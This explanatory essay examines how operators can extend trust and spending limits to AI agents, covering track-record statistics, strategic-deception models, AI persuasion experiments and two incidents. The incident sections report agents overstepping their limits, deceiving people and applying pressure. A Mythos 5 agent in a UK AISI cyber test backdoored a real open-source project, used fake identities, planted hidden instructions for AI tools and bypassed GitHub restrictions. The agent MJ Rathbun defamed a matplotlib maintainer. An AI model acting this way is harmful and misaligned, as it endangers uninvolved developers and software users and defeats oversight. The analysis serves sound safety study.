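Someone also has to notice the failures. If reviewers miss half of them, trustworthy agents will appear to succeed 99.5% of the time and untrustworthy ones 98.5%. An apparently perfect record then multiplies the odds that an agent is trustworthy by about 156 instead of 27,000. As users stop checking individual steps, the record grows faster, but each recorded success is weaker evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

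The two kinds of agent would probably handle routine purchases equally well, since an agent that would mishandle a $50,000 contract has no particular reason to fail at ordering printer paper. The record may contain few actions that would tell them apart. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones. If trustworthy agents handled these correctly 99% of the time and untrustworthy ones 90%, and the two were otherwise identical, four successes would multiply the odds that the agent is trustworthy by less than 1.5, raising the company's confidence from 95% to about 96.5%.

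Meanwhile, the amount at risk may have grown a great deal. If the company doubles the agent's $500 daily cap after every 100 tasks, the cap will reach $16,000 after 500 tasks. If those tasks gave no evidence about whether the agent is trustworthy, the chance that it is untrustworthy is still 5%.

### Advisers who tell the truth until it matters

An agent may do well on small tasks and badly on large ones because large tasks are different. Economists have also studied people who do this on purpose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing if the adviser is a friend, who shares their interests and always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. Because only conduct can show reliability, even an enemy has reason to give accurate and useful information in order to be believed later. At some point, the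 enemy gains more by using that trust to deceive than by preserving it.

A simplified version with two decisions shows why the order of the stakes matters. Suppose $500 depends on an adviser's first answer and $50,000 on the second. The adviser may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gains whatever the client loses, and the client never listens again after catching a lie. An enemy who lies in the first answer gains only $500, so one who plans ahead will tell the truth first and lie when $50,000 is at stake. A friend also tells the truth first, so the client learns nothing from the first answer. A client who was 95% confident that the adviser was a friend is still 95% confident when the $50,000 decision arrives. If the large decision had come first, the enemy would have lied immediately.

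If enemies sometimes misbehave early, good conduct is some evidence that an agent is not an enemy. If enemies lied about the first decision 40% of the time, a truthful answer would raise the client's confidence that the agent is not an enemy from 95% to about 97%.

Sobel assumed that lies are discovered. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisers with imperfect information, such as financial commentators. Honest commentators are sometimes wrong, so a false prediction doesn't prove that a commentator is dishonest. An opportunist can therefore mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. The same problem arises with the purchasing agent. Trustworthy agents also fail 1% of the time, so one bad order is only weak evidence that an agent is untrustworthy.

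These models assume a party that plans across many decisions and expects the stakes to rise. Anthropic's usage data provides no evidence that Claude Code does either. The calculation with 500 tasks is more general because it applies equally to an agent that has no plans and is bad at something it has not yet had to do.

### Raising limits in stages

Raising an agent's limits after good work is still sensible management, and companies treat new employees similarly. An agent with a permanent $500 cap must send every larger order to the manager, and the study of 1,053 testers suggests that many similar requests can reduce an approver's attention. In the models, the client also gets something in return for the risk, because an enemy who tells the truth for years in order to be believed gives years of good advice. Sobel used this to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

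Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, worked out how fast the stakes should rise. In their model, the party on probation makes the decisions, as an agent does, and may be secretly biased. An adviser knows the right answer each time and stops giving honest information after the first biased decision. The right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a biased decision-maker prefers a result that is b higher than the right answer. Losses equal the stakes multiplied by the squared distance from the preferred result.

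By deciding fairly today, the biased party loses b² times today's stakes. By following its bias today, it loses the adviser's help tomorrow. It must then guess the midpoint between 0 and 1, which is off by one half and so loses a quarter of tomorrow's stakes. The two losses are equal when

tomorrow's stakes = 4b² × today's stakes

If the stakes rise faster than this, the biased party gains more by waiting. If they rise more slowly, it shows its bias immediately, while the stakes are still low. A company that raises a cap from $500 to $50,000 after a trial period therefore gives an opportunist a strong reason to behave well during the trial.

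Atakan and colleagues illustrate their result with ten decisions, b = 1 and a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased. With these values, the stakes quadruple each time, so the last decision carries three-quarters of the total. In the arrangement that suits the adviser best, a biased decision-maker always decides fairly in the first six rounds, so the chance that the decision-maker is unbiased stays at 10%. From the seventh round on, a biased decision-maker sometimes gives in to its bias, so each fair decision raises that chance. It rises to 12.5%, then 25%, but is still only 50% after nine fair decisions in a row, just before the final one.

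But by then, eight in nine biased decision-makers have already revealed their bias, in rounds that carried between 1% and 19% of the total stakes. Atakan and colleagues also cite experiments that give the general idea some support. These tested a related two-round game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The results favoured starting small, and people who could set the stakes themselves chose to start small.

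An operator can also change the tasks as well as the stakes, an option these models leave out. Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent 20 practice contracts of the size that the higher cap would allow, and a person checks each one before any money moves. If trustworthy agents handle 99% of such contracts correctly and untrustworthy ones 80%, 20 successes multiply the odds that the agent is trustworthy by about 71. That is nearly as much as the company would learn from a typical record of 500 ordinary tasks, even if untrustworthy agents failed three times as often on them. The practice contracts lose their value if the agent can recognise them as tests and treats real ones differently, so it helps to mix them with genuine orders.

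The same reasoning applies when a company extends an arrangement from one kind of work to another. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It had used its tests of Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the safety figures it published were for Claude Code alone. In its February study, Anthropic had warned that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A good record in programming is therefore weaker evidence about how an agent will handle someone's accounts, and a record in that work will build up more slowly if people can't easily tell whether the work was right.

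Operators can also make increases easy to withdraw. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broad rules for Python and other interpreters, so that the classifier checks those commands too. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the old rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Some limits need not rise as an agent's record improves. Auto mode has a category of actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party, that the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. Companies can add their own rules to this category, and a user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

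Lowering a raised cap doesn't recover what the agent has already spent. With a cap of $16,000 a day and three days before anyone notices a problem, the company could lose $48,000, compared with $1,500 under the original cap. To limit that risk, the company could apply the higher cap only to suppliers that accept returns, and have it expire each month unless someone renews it. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the company could return the cap to $500 until the new model has handled its own 20 practice contracts.

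## Experiments that pit AI persuasion against expert humans

A good argument might raise an agent's limits in an afternoon, much faster than a good track record would. In the purchasing example, anything that raises p, the manager's chance of agreeing, also raises the amount of money the agent can move. Researchers have mostly measured how well AI persuades strangers about politics, which is quite different from persuading a manager to approve spending. But the effects are large enough to matter to an operator even if only part of them applies to managers.

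*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with skilled people. It was a project of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people taking part in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing the designs and main analyses before collecting any data. Three of the experiments measured political opinions and the fourth measured donations.

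### Political opinions

Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral instead. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information, which had worked best in earlier research.

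The researchers sought skilled human opponents for the AI. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they recruited 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote and were paid for about eight hours of research. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI, and could win a prize of up to £1,000.

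| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by 13 or 14 points, depending on which experiments one combines. It led on all ten issues. None of the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

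For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They went on to write longer messages with about 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. With the AI's effect estimated separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an estimate that pools the AI's results.)

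### Speed and length

The debaters' replies in the first experiment averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead, so in the second experiment they also tested a slowed version, which wrote about 51 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before sending them. The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points.

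They attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it fits into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed talking to it. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted the size of the shift.

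The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. The increase the researchers report implies that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, well under half as many as the slowed AI, yet the two tied. If persuasion grew with each proportional increase in claims at the same rate as it did between 12 and 37 claims, the slowed AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by answering what the other person had just written.

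The chat software also limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers had good reasons for both rules, since pasting would have let people use AI-written answers, but an employee who emails a manager faces neither restriction. Given an hour, most people can write 300 words that include a dozen figures. An agent that asks for a larger budget by email may therefore have a smaller advantage over a well-prepared colleague than the AI had over the debaters, though it can write such an email for every purchase, every day, at almost no cost.

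### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether participants could be persuaded to give up money, which changing an opinion about the pension age does not require. They received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

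Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 17.2p more. This is the basis for the claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from zero to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between the two is more certain, with a plausible range of 6.4p to 15.1p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

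The speed-and-length explanation is weaker for the donation experiment. The researchers did not test a slowed AI in it, and they cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations changed people's opinions more than their actions. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that the AI's instructions had not mentioned. They also found the AI more empathetic, which is a little surprising because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) suggested that human persuaders keep an advantage in emotional and personal appeals. People who had decided to give may have rated everything about their partner more favorably.

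When the researchers wrote to the participants again in September 2026, the shifts in political opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. The donors received a new £1, typically four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

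If the AI persuades people mainly with facts, that may be good news about human reasonableness, as the psychologist Tom Stafford argues in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. He has a point, because people who move towards the side with more evidence are doing roughly what they should. But no listener can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. The claims may also be false. When Hackenburg and colleagues ran them through an automated fact-checker, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Even true facts can mislead if the speaker leaves out those that support the other side.

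Measuring the harm requires questions with known answers, because nobody can score an opinion about the monarchy as right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this score to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. The human persuaders changed the score by only 7.8 points in each direction.

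On these figures, quiz takers would have gained from listening to Claude only if it was right more than about 55% of the time (15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1)). A good purchasing agent should be right far more often than that. If it were right 95% of the time, its persuasiveness would raise the share of correct decisions by almost 11 percentage points. But a quiz gives every question the same weight, whereas the 5% of purchasing decisions the agent gets wrong might include the $50,000 contract.

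The results also depended on the model. In a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers followed the model 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the human persuaders on the same types of question, a difference that could be chance. But DeepSeek misled people more often than the humans had when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). The comparison with DeepSeek is weaker than the one with Claude because the human persuaders took part only in the first experiment.

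Liu and colleagues also tried to explain Claude's advantage, and their explanation differs from the one about information. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, but length no longer clearly mattered once they accounted for other features of its style. Its use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" did clearly matter. The finding rests on word counts, which ignore context, and short answers to quiz questions left less room for facts than a debate about immigration. Still, AI writing tends to combine confidence with information, and an approver would do well to give the confidence less weight.

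### A manager with a budget

A 14-point shift on an opinion scale matters most when a manager was already close to granting a request, and it doesn't necessarily raise the chance of approval by 14 points. Suppose managers' readiness to sign a $50,000 request is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and they sign if it reaches 90. Without persuasion, 10% would sign. If the agent moved every manager up 14 points, 24% would sign, and its expected reach would rise from $5,500 to $12,500. But if most managers started around 20, the same shift would bring them only to about 34, and they would still refuse.

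Managers usually know more about purchasing than the participants knew about their topics. In the political experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). It was larger among people who initially opposed the position (8.7 points) than among those who initially favoured it (3.7), probably because people who already agree have less room to shift further towards the position. Even so, the result gives an operator no reason to rely on a manager's initial scepticism.

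The experiments didn't test the safeguards companies normally rely on. Participants decided alone, within minutes, and didn't have to justify their choices to anyone. A manager can ask a colleague, wait until Monday or look up the price, and will have to explain the purchase if it turns out badly. Most of these differences should make a manager harder to persuade, though it is hard to know how much each one matters. The donors may still resemble managers more than they resemble people spending their own savings, since the £1 was a windfall and a manager also spends someone else's money.

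*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to such decisions. This Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of finance, health and public policy. Participants discussed a topic with the model and then made a choice that involved committing real money. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between subjects and countries, so a result about politics in Britain is a poor guide to how well an agent could persuade a finance team in India.

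In some of these conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In others, it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, which more closely resembles the situation of an agent with a purchasing target. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so filtering flattery and false urgency out of an agent's requests might do little to change how often people agree to them.

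A manager also usually knows that the request comes from an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved judged its arguments more critically. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label on a political message is a weak reminder, and someone who supervises an agent every day has better reasons to doubt or trust it than a label provides.

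### Repeated dealings

Those reasons come from experience, and two sets of experiments have examined how experience changes persuasion. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about 1 point of that lead with each question. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Those who caught a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer did not become more cautious.

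Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people needed feedback to learn whether an AI was reliable. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right AI went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable.

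The two results are compatible because the questions differed in difficulty. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so they could often tell that Claude was wrong. In a trial of the reasoning questions, people choosing between two answers got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing, so they had no way of noticing a bad argument until someone showed them the answer.

Someone who approves a permission may get no feedback on the decision, whereas a manager who approves purchases can see unused supplies pile up in a storeroom. If an agent asks for access to the customer database and nothing goes wrong, the approver never finds out whether the task required it. Jones and colleagues also found that, in a direct comparison, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. They found that trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes.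 An approver who gets no feedback is therefore likely to keep trusting the agent as much as at the start.

The fading of the effects by September may not protect an operator much either. A donor who loses interest in the charity stops giving, but a manager will already have signed the order by the time they lose interest in the agent's argument. If the manager raised a standing limit, it stays raised after they forget why, unless it expires.

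### Agents that nobody told to persuade

All the AI persuaders in these contests had a position to argue for. An operator who deploys an agent to buy supplies doesn't normally tell it to win over the manager, though agents have put pressure on open-source maintainers without being told to. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned its recommendation, the model often defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its conclusion.

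The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the model was defending a mistake or a reasonable choice. Walsh's account also gives no figure for how many consultants changed their recommendation as a result. Still, the study makes it plausible that a manager who questions an agent's request will get a longer, more confident version of it. GPT-4 had no budget to gain in that exercise, so a model could respond this way without wanting resources.

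Kellogg and her colleagues recommend that staff check a model's claims outside the chat. For example, a manager who receives a budget request from an agent could look up stock levels and prices in the company's own records before reading the agent's case. Training may also help, but one participant in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) still agreed to pay an AI after being trained, because it had promised a refund if things did not work out.

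The operator can also limit how much the agent may write. A request form limited to fifty words, with no follow-up messages, would remove the advantage that the AI lost when it was slowed. The agent would still be persuasive, since the slowed AI shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, as much as debaters who were paid to prepare for 16 hours. But a short request is easier to check, because a manager can check four claims before signing and is unlikely to check 37.

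## Two attempts by AI agents to sway open-source maintainers

The manager in the purchasing example works for the company that runs the agent. Agents also send requests to outsiders, and open-source software gives them many chances to. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, which is a set of edits with an explanation. Only a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, can merge the edits into the code that everyone else downloads.

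In Miller's terms, an agent with a GitHub account has permission to propose changes but not to merge them. If a maintainer merges whatever it proposes, the agent has authority over the project's code and, through later updates, over the computers of people who install it. The operator can stop the agent from opening pull requests but cannot control how maintainers respond to them. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that maintainers will probably see neither the agent's original task nor the reasoning that brought it to their project. They may still have to work out whether the agent's initiative, which benefits its operator, has become an attack.

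### A cyber test that reached real developers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), an article from the security news site The Hacker News, cautions that the two models may not have faced the same conditions.

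Most of the 19 actions were part of a long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. While searching the internet for anything connected with its exercise, the agent found a public project whose name matched a word from the exercise's theme. It treated the project as part of the simulated company, although neither the project nor the two developers it later targeted had any connection with the test. It then planned a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. It intended to get malicious code into the project, wait for an automatic update to install the code on a machine inside the range, and take control of that machine.

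The agent hid the malicious code in a pull request that also fixed a real bug, and wrote to the developers under invented names. When a bystander warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new version. It also posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent timed the second account's comment so that it would not look coordinated. The false endorsement was therefore evidently deliberate, whoever the agent thought it was addressing.

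The maintainer closed the pull request. The effort lasted about 34 hours. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Only part of this was persuasion. The second account's comment and the messages urging the developers to merge the code were social engineering. But some of the files sent to the developers were malicious, and the agent planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding tools run its code. If any of this had worked, the agent would have controlled computers whose owners had given it no access, which is a breach in the ordinary sense. It also bypassed some of GitHub's restrictions, and GitHub confirmed that some of its actions violated the site's terms.

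The 19 actions also include some that were not attempts to influence people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes the actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as setting up attack tools on the public internet, which four Mythos 5 runs also did. In other actions, agents in separate runs cooperated.

### What AISI had allowed

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Errors in some task prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks these errors contributed to agents leaving that scope, but some agents also did so in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The agents had no instructions for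 or against deceiving people.

Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up in this way attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Social engineering is a normal part of hacking, so her point applies to the false identities as well as the malware. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, agrees that the test was reasonable science but is more worried by the result. He argues that AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to stop their models from taking unauthorised routes, and that several have still failed.

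Later replays of the incident give Hobbhahn's view some support. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports an analysis published on 23 October in which Anthropic restarted models from a point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. If open internet access and missing filters fully explained the attack, the other models should have attacked about as often. However, the replays started from a situation that one agent had already got itself into, so the 83% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would get there by itself.

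### Whether the agent knew the people were real

If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real. AISI could not determine in August whether it did. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

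AISI ran a more direct test in October, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the agent's work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out, or justify it by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

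AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that allow the task to continue. Errors that all point in one direction suggest a bias and make an innocent misunderstanding a less likely explanation of the original incident, but they don't show that the model wanted to hurt anyone. The replays were also tests, so a model might doubt a statement that the target was real, even one in its own notes. But an agent might dismiss such a statement in the same way during ordinary work, where it is true.

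Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR, which evaluates AI models, on an independent review. AISI had listed no such review among its posts by 26 October, so the main analyses so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

### A prohibition in simulated tests

AISI has also tested whether an instruction would have helped. In September, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on difficult cyber exercises. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so Astra could not reach any real person or project. The scenarios made internet access look incidentally available. According to Gooding, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when researchers said nothing about whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%)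 when they explicitly prohibited internet use.

With only two cases, the true rate under the prohibition could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Even at the top of that range, one added instruction would have prevented almost nine-tenths of the attacks. In the Mythos 5 replays, by contrast, researchers supplied a fact about the target and let the model decide what followed from it. The two experiments used different models and exercises, so they can't prove that rules work better than facts. Still, a rule takes little effort to write, and AISI's July agents had no rule covering contact with outsiders.

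Astra otherwise behaved similarly to the July agent. It invented identities to deceive simulated developers and sometimes built trust with honest contributions before submitting malicious ones. The enemy in Sobel's model likewise tells the truth until it gains more by lying.

In a subset of cases chosen because they seemed likely to produce violations, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised them as automated. An approval step is of little use if an agent accepts an automatic reply as consent.

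Astra often recognised that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, the 12% figure overstates how often it would attack real maintainers. AISI is running further experiments on this, and notes that other models have wrongly declared real environments to be simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an agent put pressure on a maintainer without using malicious code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents. It had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to spare its volunteers extra work.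 He had also set this task aside for beginners. Writing it up had taken him longer than making the change would have, and that effort is wasted on an agent that will not become a regular contributor.

The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and included several invented facts. He took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published a second post about "gatekeeping" and a third announcing a truce. According to the Longterm Wiki, it also apologised on the pull request for a response that had been "inappropriate and personal". The maintainers never merged the change. After further discussion, they decided that the speed gain depended too much on the particular machine to justify merging the code, whoever had written it.

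The post did persuade other people, however. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog and readers hadn't seen his account or the full discussion. These comments aren't a representative sample, and the commenters had no power to merge anything. But a volunteer who isn't persuaded may still give way to end a public argument.

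Shambaugh was unusually hard to intimidate. He had already worked out that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive stranger might turn up at his house. He had also experimented with such agents himself, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply. A maintainer who had less time, or who mistook the agent for a person, might have found it easier to accept a harmless-looking change.

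### The person behind MJ Rathbun

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the bad feedback only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

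The operator had limited the agent's access in a conventional way, running it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. As far as anyone knows, those limits held. They did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog, and the operator had given it both on purpose.

A text file described the agent's personality. It contained the phrase "scientific programming God" as a description of the agent, along with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down if it was right, but also not to be unpleasant to people. OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite this file, and the operator does not know when some of the more combative lines appeared. The operator, the agent, or both may have written them.

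Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person writing or prompting the posts by hand. His main evidence is a 59-hour stretch of activity, day and night, with the attack published eight hours in. The speed of the research and the style of the posts also suggest a machine. This evidence makes it unlikely that there was no agent, but it does less to rule out an order or approval from the operator, who could have sent a one-line instruction at any time during those 59 hours. There are no public logs of exchanges between the operator and the agent, and an anonymous operator has a reason to play down any part in the attack.

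Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether someone told the agent to do this, because easy, untraceable harassment is a problem either way. That seems right for the maintainer being harassed. But an operator who means no harm needs to know whether an agent will do this unprompted, because if it will, someone needs to read its posts before they go out.

### Deception and public pressure

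MJ Rathbun's post was unfair and partly false, but it appeared under the agent's own name, and Shambaugh knew whose interests it served. The Mythos 5 agent concealed what its code did and who was speaking. That is worse for an approver, who can discount a complaint from the party seeking approval but will reasonably give weight to an independent reviewer. Both agents tried to make the maintainer look isolated, MJ Rathbun by appealing to a real audience and the Mythos 5 agent by inventing a supporter.

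Matplotlib's policy gave Shambaugh a good defence, since no argument for the code could change the fact that an AI had submitted it. But the policy works only when maintainers can recognise agents. The Mythos 5 agent used false human identities, and a maintainer who relied on a ban on AI contributions might have let its code through. Reading and testing the code protects against both kinds of attempt, but takes much more of volunteers' time.

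Neither agent is known to have been instructed to deceive or attack anyone. Each had an objective, plenty of freedom in how to pursue it, and someone in its way who could refuse. MJ Rathbun's instructions also encouraged it to argue. Neither got its code accepted, although AI was persuasive in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Unlike the participants in those experiments, maintainers can inspect what an agent wants them to accept, and they have no deadline.

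The operators responded very differently once they found out what their agents had done. AISI stopped all its runs, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, and published an account. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, and it went on submitting code to other projects. Its activity on GitHub stopped only around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh now wants rules that would let people trace an agent to whoever runs it.

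### How narrow the margin was

AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The best evidence for this is the experience of the bystander, who suspected malware and so ran the code in an isolated environment. According to the diagram that Willison reproduces, the agent briefly had access to that environment. On an ordinary computer, it would have had access to the bystander's files, and caution prevented this more than luck did.

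The published accounts don't establish how close the maintainer came to merging the pull request. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, while The Hacker News emphasises the bystander who read it and warned about it. If the maintainer would have refused it even without the warning, the project had two independent defences and a merge was less likely than it appears. Otherwise, the project's users were protected by a volunteer who had no duty to check the code.

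The agent's plan would have failed even if the maintainer had merged the code, because the project had no connection to the machine the agent was trying to reach. Merging the code would still have put the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the software at risk.

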